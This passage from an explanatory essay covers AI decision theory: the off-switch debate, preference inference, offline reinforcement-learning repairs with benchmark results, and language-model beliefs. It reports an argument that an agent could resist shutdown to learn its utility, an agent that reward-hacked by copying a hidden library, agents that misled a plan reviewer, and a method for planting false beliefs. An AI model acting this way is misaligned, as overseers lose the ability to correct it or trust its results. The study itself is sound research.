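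Suppose ten candidate utility functions are equally likely. The agent would get 100 by optimizing the right one and 0 by optimizing any of the others, while people left to themselves would get 40 whichever is right. Guessing has an expected utility of 10, and allowing shutdown has an expected utility of 40. But if the agent resists shutdown, finds out which candidate is right and then optimizes it, it gets 100 minus the utility lost in finding out. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the start.

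Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about utility. They warned that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide. In the example with +10 and −20, the robot's expected utility is 9.3 if it runs a test that reveals the act's true value but lowers utility by 0.2, and 8.98 if it defers to a human who errs 5% of the time.

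If the right utility function is among the candidates, people may be happy with the result. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what happens if it isn't, with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure of the colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour. Once they say red, it has no more reason to listen to them.

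Making people's behaviour uninformative doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that can't learn from people has no reason to defer to them. It maximizes the average of the candidate utility functions, as if that average were a fixed utility function. The same problem arises with the rule by which the agent learns, since the agent will resist attempts to change it.

The 2022 post also reports a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, who calls this kind of set-up an assistance game. Russell replied that the AI in the story could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips. He said an agent with a weak prior would converge gradually, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. If observing people might do any harm, it would ask permission for that too. If the prior left out the true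 utility function but included one that gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, Russell argued, people would probably still do much better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before the agent is certain. He expects any learning rule that people now know how to state to end up far from human values. Even an AI with a perfect rule wouldn't let people switch it off, although nobody would need to.

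According to the post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. I think Russell is right that such a catastrophe needs a bad prior or a bad model of human behaviour, but an agent can easily have either. Any agent with a finite list of candidate utility functions gives zero probability to all others. The delivery program that misread its owner had the right answer on its list and still converged on the wrong one. Russell's 99.9% is the result designers hope for, but they can't use it to tell whether their prior will produce that result. However, Yudkowsky did not prove that every rule we can state must end up far from human values.

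### Preferences or mistakes

The delivery program could have avoided its error if the owner's behaviour had shown both what he wanted and where he went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal both. Their term *planner* means whatever turns a person's preferences into actions, including biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any utility function, some planner produces that behaviour from that function, because one possible planner ignores the utility function and does whatever the person does.

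So the program could explain the owner's daily trip through the valley in any of these ways:

- He dislikes crashes and plans sensibly.
- He loves crashes and always picks the worst act by his own standards.
- He cares about nothing and takes the valley out of habit.
- He values taking the valley road for its own sake.

As we saw earlier, the same choices can fit different combinations of probabilities and utilities, and the owner's mistakes add another unknown. Watching the owner in more situations won't help, because each explanation can also fit the new choices.

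Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, reversing the signs in both the planner and the utility function takes very little extra code, so the explanation that the man loves crashes and plans terribly is about as simple as the explanation that he hates them and plans well. The explanations that he cares about nothing, or that he wants to do exactly what he does, are close to the simplest possible.

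They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than these. It has to say how strong each bias is, and people's judgements about this vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and they sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

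Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't derive these assumptions from observation. They compare this with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". People understand one another as well as they do because they share many of these assumptions. Looking inside the owner's head might reveal how he makes his choice, but we would still need a standard to say which steps were mistakes.

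### What other information can settle

For some tasks, rough assumptions about how people choose are good enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods in economics and machine learning that infer preferences by assuming that people choose more or less rationally. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and safety. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Sometimes we also know the objective in advance. A chess player wants to win, so if she loses her queen for nothing, we infer that she made a mistake rather than that she wanted to lose it.

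Even perfect knowledge of the planner leaves the reward function partly ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a quantity attached to each state. For instance, adding a reward of 5 for arriving at a depot and a penalty of 5 for leaving it doesn't change a program's choices (ignoring any discount for delay). This is harmless until the firm lets vans finish the day at the depot. The program then sends them there because it gets the reward without the later penalty.

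How much an assistant can learn from a person's choice also depends on the situation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if an action is best under both a person's true goal and another goal, seeing it can't make an assistant certain which goal is the true one, however rational the person is. On a morning with an even chance of ice, an owner should take the valley road whether he values a crash at −40 or at −10, so his choice doesn't reveal which value he holds. If he knows that the program is watching, he can help it learn by travelling on a morning when the best road depends on which utility he has.

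Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an observer who sees which options a user tries but not whether they succeed. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 70% of the time, so the observer can't tell the two apart, however long it watches.

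Intervention can help an observer detect a different bias, confirmation bias. In the model that Biechy and colleagues use, the surer a user is that an option works, the more failures they discount. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user sticks with it. But this test can't distinguish an unbiased user from one who overlooks some successes and recognizes every failure, because both give up. It also requires the observer to sabotage the person it is supposed to help. Measuring how often the option works would be kinder. If we assume that the user wants the option to work, it would also reveal when they believe the success rate is 70% and it is actually 40%.

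*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) considers systems that learn from people's ratings, and adjusts how rational the system assumes each piece of feedback to be. Earlier methods set one level of rationality for a whole situation, so when they discounted biased answers, they also discounted those of people who had avoided the bias.

### Whose preferences, and revealed how

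All this supports the commenter who saw no difference between a bug in the world model and a bug in an indirectly defined utility. What the owner wants is a fact about the owner, so an agent that gets it wrong has a false belief. A designer should correct the agent's prior or its model of the owner's behaviour to make it more accurate, just as with its estimate of ice. For this kind of agent, the rule that beliefs must match the world applies to most of what an ordinary agent keeps in its utility function.

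It doesn't determine whom the agent should serve. Suppose the owner values a crash at −10 and the driver, who would be in the van, values it at −100. The mountain road scores 6 by the owner's utilities and −12 by the driver's, while the valley road scores 4 by both. Even perfectly accurate beliefs about both people's utilities would not settle which road the program should take.

Averaging the two doesn't avoid the question, because the result depends on the scale of each man's utilities, and their choices don't show which scale is right. The owner prefers the mountain by 2 and the driver prefers the valley by 16, so with equal weights the valley wins. If we divided all the driver's utilities by ten, he would make the same choices but prefer the valley by only 1.6, and the mountain would win.

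The designer must also decide what counts as revealing a preference. The owner may choose one thing, say another, and want a third after thinking it over. Even if the program asks him, the designer must specify how it uses his answer. Suppose he really values a crash at −40 and will say so on Monday unless someone persuades him to say −10. If the program defines the utility of a crash as whatever he says on Monday, it gains by persuading him to say −10, since its best option will then be worth 6 instead of 4. If it uses his answer only as evidence of what he wanted all along, it gains nothing, because an answer it talked him into isn't evidence of that. But a designer who chooses the second program has also decided not to count preferences the owner acquires through persuasion, even when a good argument persuaded him.

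## Planning with a learned model: penalize the reward, or change the model

The delivery program had accurate information about the roads but not about what its owner wanted. *Offline reinforcement learning* usually has the opposite problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose acts that earn a high total reward, which serves as its utility. In the offline version, the agent can't experiment and must learn from a fixed set of records, which suits fields such as medicine and driving, where experiments are dangerous. The designers often know the reward function, but the agent has to learn a model of what each act leads to, and then plans with that model.

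### How planning finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a program learns a model from a log of past deliveries. The log contains hundreds of trips along a road that is worth 50, but only two along a forest track, both on dry days, so the model predicts that the track is worth 100. The track usually floods and is actually worth 10. The program takes the track every day and gets 10 instead of 50.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and it can happen even if the model is right on average. Suppose there are 20 such tracks, each worth 10, and the model's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The model has only a 9% chance of predicting more than 50 for any given track, but an 85% chance of doing so for at least one of the 20. The planner picks the track with the highest prediction, which is probably one the model badly overestimates.

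An agent that could learn from its own trips would soon discover the flooding. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that algorithms for such agents often deliberately overrate uncertain acts so that the agent will try them. Offline, the same optimism leads the agent to choose acts on which it has little data, so designers make the agent underrate those acts instead.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots in a learned model with no safeguard. Several robots improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests they had begun to exploit the model. Still, training without a safeguard often did as well as the best methods that used no model.

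### Penalizing the reward

MOPO, or model-based offline policy optimization, leaves the model's predictions alone and reduces the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, define the new reward as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for act *a* in state *s*, u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about what happens next, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, and u is 2 for the road and 60 for the track. The road then scores 48 and the track 40, so the program takes the road, as it would for any λ above about 0.86.

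The formula comes from a proof about policies, which are rules for choosing an act in each state. A policy's total reward in the model differs from its total reward in reality because the model overrates or underrates the states that follow each act. Calculating these errors exactly requires the true values of the states, but a limit on rewards also limits the errors. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, and each step into the future multiplies rewards by a discount γ, no state's value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The error at each step is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the learned and true probabilities of the next state.

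If u is never smaller than this distance, setting λ to γr_max/(1 − γ) guarantees that a policy's real expected reward is at least what the penalized model predicts. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy MOPO learns falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty the other policy would encounter. The policy that produced the records rarely went where the model is uncertain, so MOPO's policy should do about as well or better.

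The working version has no such guarantee. It trains several neural networks and uses the largest spread any of them predicts as u, and the user chooses λ. With rewards of at most 1 and a γ of 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99, so a u of 0.1 subtracts 9.9 from the reward, almost ten times the largest reward for a single step. In the delivery example, a penalty of 60 gives the right choice but leaves the track's score at 40, four times its true value. A guaranteed lower bound would require a penalty of at least 90.

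### Changing the model

MOReL, or model-based offline reinforcement learning, changes what the model predicts. Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks and treat an act as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. In the altered model, every unknown act leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward. If HALT is worth −100, the forest track scores −100, even if the networks predict a good outcome.

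MOPO's softer penalty lets the agent cross a small unfamiliar area to reach a familiar one, which Yu and colleagues consider a possible advantage. Suppose an unfamiliar lane carries a penalty of 10 and leads to a well-known highway worth 80, while a familiar road is worth 50. MOPO values the lane route at 70 and takes it. MOReL predicts that the trip will end in the lane, so it takes the familiar road. MOReL makes the better choice if the lane is a dead end.

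Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty, because they think neural networks estimate it unreliably. Their method, RAMBO, is a game between the agent and its model. The agent adjusts its policy to earn more reward in the model, and the training process then adjusts the model to make that policy earn less. The model must also go on fitting the records, so training minimizes

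λV − the average log-probability of the recorded outcomes,

where V is the policy's expected reward in the model and λ is now the weight given to pessimism.

Hundreds of trips keep the model's prediction for the familiar road near 50, but the two trips along the forest track do little to stop the track's prediction from falling. Once the track's prediction drops below 50, the agent switches to the road, and lowering that prediction further no longer reduces V. In this simplified case, the model might settle on 49 for the track, which is still far from the true value of 10.

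| Method | Score of the familiar road | Score of the forest track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50 | 100 | track |
| MOPO, with λ = 1 | 48 | 40 | road |
| MOReL, with HALT worth −100 | 50 | −100 | road |
| RAMBO, simplified | 50 | 49 | road |
| Accurate model | 50 | 10 | road |

Rigter and colleagues say that MOPO and MOReL modify only the reward. That is true of MOPO, but MOReL, as defined, also changes the predicted result of every unknown act, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as changing both. The difference doesn't matter for a single choice between the road and the track, because subtracting 200 from the track's reward would also give the track a score of −100. RAMBO clearly changes the agent's beliefs, and its agent resembles the pessimist in the formula that linked risk aversion to worst-case beliefs.

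### The benchmark results

Rigter and colleagues compared the three methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The main tests used three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Each robot had four datasets: random behaviour, the behaviour of a partly trained agent ("medium"), everything that agent had experienced during training ("medium-replay"), and a mix of medium and expert behaviour ("medium-expert"). A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The averages across the three robots are below, with simple imitation of the recorded behaviour for comparison.

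| Dataset | MOPO | MOReL | RAMBO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 38.8 | 24.4 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 39.1 | 71.8 | 85.8 | 23.9 |
| Medium-replay | 58.9 | 61.2 | 83.5 | 20.5 |
| Medium-expert | 25.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 51.4 |
| All twelve | 34.5 | 64.4 | 68.9 | 25.1 |

The two methods that change the model did better overall, but this is weak evidence that changing the model is the better repair, because the methods also differ in many other ways, including how they train the policy. Experiments that remove only the repair are more informative. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, the algorithm underlying MOPO averaged 23.5 without the penalty and 36.7 with it. RAMBO averaged 57.9 without its pessimism and 68.9 with it. Both repairs helped by similar amounts, and RAMBO scored higher without its repair than MOPO did with the penalty.

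All three methods did badly on a harder set of tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to find its way through mazes. MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all six datasets and RAMBO averaged 11, while the best model-free method averaged 63.

### What later tests found

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested whether errors in the world model were the problem, as the success of these repairs had suggested. It replaced the learned model with the true one, much as the manager could give each delivery program the exact odds of a crash. If model errors were the problem, the agent should then have done well without a penalty, but every method that relied on such penalties failed completely in most environments.

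The proposed explanation is that the agent misjudges the value of some states. It practises on short imagined runs, and it can reach these states only in the last step of a run. It uses its estimates of their value but never acts from the states themselves, so it never corrects the estimates. If this is right, the penalties may have worked partly by accident, by keeping the agent away from states it had misvalued for this reason.

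The early comparisons also depended on generous tuning. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often chose settings for supposedly offline methods by trying them in the real environment, without saying how often they did so. Jackson and colleagues retested ten algorithms on nine datasets, taking the settings from ranges in the original papers and counting every trial run. RAMBO was not among the ten. On the six datasets that didn't involve running or hopping, MOPO and MOReL never ranked above sixth and never beat imitation, however many trials they were allowed. Jackson and colleagues then kept MOPO's world model but replaced the algorithm that learns a policy from it. This new method beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets, which again suggests that much of the trouble was not in the model.

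*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a wider comparison of how agents cope when conditions change after training, for example when friction increases or a sensor becomes noisy. It includes MOPO as a standard method and RAMBO as one of fourteen "robust" ones. The robust methods, many of which can experiment during training, led the standard methods by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Most of the gains from robust methods that learn only from records were small.

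Designers still use both reward penalties and model changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for physical robots. The recent comparisons don't show that either approach is generally better.

### Tuning and diagnosis

None of the three original papers tests whether a penalty or a pessimistic model is easier to tune, or which makes faults easier to find. Each describes the difficulties of its own method.

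MOPO needs a larger λ if its networks understate their errors and a smaller one if they overstate them, but the user can't see the true errors. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records contain expert behaviour. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the best settings depend heavily on how the designer measures uncertainty. With careful tuning, simple measures still produced some of the best results at the time, typically with longer imagined runs and larger penalties than designers had been using.

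A penalty that is too strong can steer an agent away from the best outcome in its data. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) tests a related method that subtracts more reward for acts with fewer records. In simple grid worlds where acts have predictable results, every penalty strength tried gave the best possible policy. On FrozenLake, a game in which the agent slips at random while crossing ice, a strong penalty made the agent do worse than if it had acted at random. Few of the recorded runs reached the goal, so the penalty discouraged the acts that led there.

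RAMBO doesn't need an estimate of uncertainty, but its results depend on the weight of its pessimism and the length of its imagined runs. Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of these settings on each dataset and reported the one that performed best in the real simulator. They also tried choosing among the three using only information from the offline training, namely the size and stability of the agent's value estimates. This lowered the average score on the running and hopping tasks only slightly, from 68.9 to 65.5. On some datasets, the best setting had no pessimism.

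MOReL requires a threshold for disagreement. Throughout training, Kidambi and colleagues compared each policy's score in the pessimistic model with its score in the real environment. The two rose together, and the model's score never greatly exceeded the real one. A designer who saw such a gap would know that the agent had found an error in the model that the threshold had missed. This check requires trials in the real environment, which an offline designer may not be able to run.

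MOPO should be easier to inspect than RAMBO in one respect, because a designer can read the predicted result, the uncertainty and the penalty separately. If RAMBO's model predicts that the track is worth 49, the designer can't tell whether that number came from the records or from the pessimistic training without comparing it with the prediction from before that training.

### Ignorance that a single prediction leaves out

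Both kinds of repair look improper by the 2013 standard. MOPO's penalty doesn't express a preference of the delivery firm's, because the firm doesn't mind if several neural networks disagree. The changed model says that an unfamiliar track leads with certainty to a permanent halt, which nobody believes. The designers are trying to represent how little anyone can learn about the track from two dry trips. The single prediction of 100 leaves this out.

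An accurate belief could directly include the chance that the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose that, of the other tracks a model has valued at 100 after two trips, a quarter were worth 100 and the rest were worth 10. The best estimate for the forest track is then 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 10 = 32.5, so the program needs no penalty to choose the road. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes this kind of Bayesian approach, using an ensemble of models without deliberate pessimism.

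The difference matters if the program can learn. Suppose it will make 100 trips, and one trip on the track is enough to learn the track's value. Trying the track once and then using the better route gives an expected total of 32.5 + 99 × (0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50) = 6,220, compared with 5,000 for always taking the road. A program whose model has the track leading to HALT will never try it.

The kind of uncertainty the penalty measures also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that penalties in the style of MOPO typically measure uncertainty from lack of data, not randomness in the world. But Yu and colleagues designed their measure to capture both. Suppose the firm has recorded thousands of trips over the mountain road, and its model accurately predicts that ice will form one morning in five. The results of trips still vary widely, so the model predicts a large spread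 and MOPO penalizes the road. The firm's utility of −40 for a crash already covers that risk, so the extra penalty makes the program more averse to risk than the firm is.

Disagreement between networks doesn't have this fault, because networks trained on thousands of trips will agree on the odds of ice. But if all four networks make the same mistake about the forest track, they will also agree, and MOReL will treat the track as known.

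MOPO's penalty is still a better patch than the fixed −120 for a crash, because retraining the model on new trips will shrink the part of the penalty that comes from missing data. If the track were really worth 90 and further trips reduced u to 2, the program would score it at 88 and start using it. The penalty is best understood as a temporary allowance for error, recorded in the reward function because the planner has no other place for it.

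Keeping the penalty separate from the predictions also makes the model easier to reuse. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run, and changed the reward so that the agent had to jump while running. The best run in the records scored 1,809 under the new reward. An agent trained in the learned model without a penalty averaged 2,971, and MOPO averaged 4,017. RAMBO, by contrast, changes the model's predictions to lower the current policy's expected reward, so a model trained for running would probably be pessimistic in the wrong places for jumping.

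### Models trained for decisions instead of accuracy

Accuracy remains the ideal in all three repairs, which depart from it only where the data are thin. Other researchers reject accuracy as the aim of training, which directly challenges the rule that a model should not depend on what its user wants.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that designers usually train a model to give the recorded outcomes a high probability, then use it to earn reward, which played no part in its training. Better predictions therefore don't necessarily lead to more reward, a problem called *objective mismatch*. Wei, Lambert and colleagues report the same problem in a later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), writing that accuracy is "often not correlated with action quality".

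In the van program, for example, the firm's utilities make the valley road better whenever the chance of ice is above 12%. Suppose the true chance is 13%. If the forecast is 11%, it is off by only two points, but the program wrongly sends the van over the mountain. With a forecast of 50%, which is off by 37 points, the program correctly chooses the valley.

One response is to have the model represent only what the planner needs. Planners commonly estimate the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states that may follow, a calculation called a Bellman update. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models *value equivalent* if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A model with limited capacity can then leave out everything that doesn't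 affect those updates. Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of several systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned to play chess and Go.

A value-equivalent model can be false as well as incomplete. Suppose a trip through the valley is equally likely to be slow, worth 2, or fast, worth 6. A model in which every trip is average and worth 4 leads to the same plans. If the firm then signs a contract with a heavy fine for slow deliveries, making a slow trip worth −20, the expected value of the valley road falls to −7. The program still values the road at 4 because its model contains no slow trips.

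*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) removes the mismatch in another way, by training the model and the policy on a single objective that is a lower bound on the expected reward. Training pushes the model towards realistic predictions and, much as MOPO does, pushes the policy away from states where the predictions look unrealistic.

### What a decision-trained forecast loses

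The same idea appeared in operations research, the study of how to schedule, route and allocate things efficiently. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, train forecasts to reduce the cost of the decisions that people base on them. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) writes their loss function as

ℓ(ĉ, c) = c · w*(ĉ) − z*(c).

Here ĉ is the list of predicted costs and c is the list of actual ones. The decision w*(ĉ) would be the best if the predictions were right, and the first term is its actual cost. The second term, z*(c), is the lowest achievable cost. The loss is therefore zero whenever the predictions lead to the best decision, no matter how inaccurate they are.

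Suppose the valley road always takes 40 minutes. The mountain road takes 30 minutes with no snow, 30 with light snow and 90 with heavy snow, and each kind of morning is equally common. The forecasting program can only fit a straight line, so each step up in snowfall must add the same number of minutes. The most accurate line, by average squared error, predicts 20, 50 and 80 minutes for the mountain road. With these predictions, the van takes the valley road on mornings with light snow, which wastes 10 minutes. Lowering the whole line by 15 minutes gives predictions of 5, 35 and 65, which lead to the faster road every morning.

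| | Most accurate line | Line trained for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for no, light and heavy snow | 20, 50, 80 | 5, 35, 65 |
| Average squared error | 200 | 425 |
| Average delay, if the valley takes 40 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 0 |
| Average delay, if the valley takes 70 minutes | 0 | 6.7 minutes |

The last row shows what happens if roadworks slow the valley route to 70 minutes. The accurate line now leads to the right choice on every kind of morning. The other line predicts 65 minutes for the mountain in heavy snow, so the program sends the van that way and the trip takes 90. Someone could retrain the forecast for the new situation, but only if the firm had kept the original records and noticed that the forecast needed retraining.

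Training on this loss directly is difficult. Lowering the accurate line by 5 minutes changes no decisions and so leaves the loss the same, but lowering it by 11 suddenly changes what the program does in light snow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a smoother substitute called SPO+, and prove that under mild conditions and with enough data, minimizing it also minimizes the original loss. In their tests on finding shortest paths and choosing investments, the improvements were largest when the forecasting model was *misspecified*, meaning that, like the straight line in the example, it couldn't represent the true relationship.

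A program that could draw a bent line would predict 30, 30 and 90, and would make the right decision both before and after the roadworks. So accuracy and good decisions conflict mainly when a model is too simple, or has too little data, to be accurate everywhere. Some errors are then unavoidable, and it's reasonable to let what the firm wants influence where they fall. The 2013 rule doesn't settle where they should fall, because a map can only match the world "as closely as possible" under some measure of closeness, and squared error is only one of many.

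But the decision-trained line still predicts five minutes for a trip that takes 30, so the firm will also need the accurate line if it wants to tell customers when to expect their parcels.

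## Language models: finding and correcting false beliefs and wrong preferences

The planning programs kept their predictions and their rewards in separate places, so a designer could choose which to change. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no explicit probability function for events in the world and no explicit utility function. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each word (or part of a word) is to come next in a text. Developers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts text people have written, then adjust them further so that it gives answers people rate highly and completes tasks that a program can score.

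A language model's next-word probabilities are estimates of how a text will continue, not beliefs about the world. After "Flat-earthers think that the Earth is", a good model gives "flat" a high probability because that is how the sentence usually ends. Researchers who speak of a model's beliefs mostly mean patterns in what it says and does across many questions. Its preferences are patterns too, and the same weights produce both.

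### Whether a utility function fits the choices

A model might still choose as if it had a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests this by collecting a model's choices across many scenarios and checking whether a single utility function accounts for them.

Suppose a model picks outcome A over outcome B four times as often as it picks B over A, and picks B over C three times as often as the reverse. In a standard model of noisy choice these odds multiply, so it should pick A over C with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time. If it picks A only half the time, no utilities fit all its answers. The same odds imply utilities of 2.48 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C, which gambles can test further. An even chance of A or C is worth 1.24, so the model should choose that gamble over B about 54% of the time.

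*Utility Engineering* reports that models' stated preferences show this kind of consistency, and that more capable models show more of it. The paper concludes that adjusting a model's behaviour may not be enough to steer it once it acts more independently, and proposes that researchers study and change its utilities directly.

A model that imitates people will answer many of these questions consistently, whether or not anything inside it works like a utility function, because people agree in their writing that saving a life is better than finding a coin. Its answers to a questionnaire also may not predict what it does when it can run programs or spend money. Nor does a good fit separate utilities from beliefs, since a model that ranks AI research above a malaria charity may expect the research to succeed, like April, or may care more about success, like Autumn.

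Even if a set of probabilities and utilities fit a language model's choices perfectly, a developer could not correct the model by editing those numbers. The delivery firm's manager can change the utility of a crash from −10 to −40, but no single weight in a language model stores that utility. Developers have to train the model on new material, give it different instructions, or alter its internal activity.

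### Scoring a forecast and judging an answer

People can test a model's beliefs against the facts, at least where the answer is known or will be. One common measure of calibration groups a model's answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 72 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 58 right. The gaps are 18 points and 2 points, so its average calibration error is 10 points. The answer key may contain mistakes, but people who want different things from the model can check it and agree.

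*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes a test of this kind among its measures of ten common faults in language models. Most of the ten concern conduct more than knowledge, such as helping with harmful requests or seeking power for no good reason. The paper measures these partly through audits in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario and plays the user, and another grades the conversation from 1 to 10 against a written rubric. When the user tries to trick the model into helping with a harmful request, a clear refusal gets 1 and concrete help gets 8 or more. Someone had to decide what counts as harmful and how much help is too much. People disagree about these decisions, and no later event will show who was right.

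A model can also exploit a score for its conduct, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In training, the score is usually a reward that comes from a program or from another model that has learned what people approve of. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software library it couldn't see, though it could compare its own results with the library's. The agent found a way into where the original was stored and copied it. Because the reward depended on matching the original, the copy received the full reward, and training made the agent more likely to do the same again.

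The study of the ten faults measured how often this happens when the only aim is a higher score. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to raise the scores of smaller models. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In 10 it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans; some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

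A monitor caught the cases above, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about errors that nobody catches. It argues that much AI safety research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if the AIs doing the research don't sabotage it, their work could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes, leaving people confident in a system that isn't safe. By contrast, many mistaken forecasts are discovered within weeks.

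A wrong answer doesn't show whether a false belief or a wrong preference produced it. Suppose a user insists that cakes bake at 450°F and the model agrees. Someone can ask the same question in a new conversation without suggesting an answer. If the model now says 350°F, its belief was right and it was giving way to the user. If it still says 450°F, its belief is wrong. Chen and colleagues use this contrast to define two of their faults, sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion instead of holding to the truth) and deception (saying something the model "privately knows to be false" under pressure). So a test for either has to establish what the model believes before it can show what the model prefers.

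### Planting a fact with invented documents

The most thorough work on changing a language model's beliefs uses *synthetic document finetuning*, a method that Rowan Wang of Anthropic and colleagues described in 2025. The researcher writes several paragraphs about a world in which some statement is true. A language model then turns these into thousands of varied documents, such as news reports, academic papers and textbook chapters. The researcher trains the target model to predict these documents, just as its developer trained it to predict text from the web.

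Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, investigated whether a model trained this way holds the new belief or only repeats it. They planted 24 statements, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Nearly all of this work uses false statements, because a model that gives a true answer may have known it already. For each statement, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag marking the invented documents, the model tended to bring up the planted statement in unrelated conversations.

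Two other methods served as comparisons. One gave the model the most persuasive of 20 sets of instructions written by another model. The other was a "mechanistic" edit, which changes the weights that seem to store a fact.

They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Whether the model uses it.** A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that number into the code for a smart oven. It should also take the heat into account when it estimates how much bakeries spend on repairing equipment.
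- **Whether it survives a challenge.** They told the model that someone had trained it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the planted fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Whether it looks like knowledge from inside.** A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the activity inside a network as it processes a statement, and learns to tell true statements from false ones.

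Instructions did well on the first measure because the model used the false fact in its work, but it often abandoned the fact when the second model argued against it. The mechanistic edits did badly on all three measures, often getting only one consequence of a fact into the model. The invented documents did well on all three, except when the statement was too absurd. In most cases, they also caused a standard probe to class the planted falsehood as true and the original truth as false.

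Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on a smaller model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more facts that they hadn't planted. They trained probes on all but one of these 60 topics and tested whether the probes could classify the one left out.

| Kind of planted falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | generally held | missed all of them |
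| An event before the data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | generally held | missed three out of five |
| A technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | generally held | detected them |
| A contradiction of basic science or history | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | some gave way | detected them |

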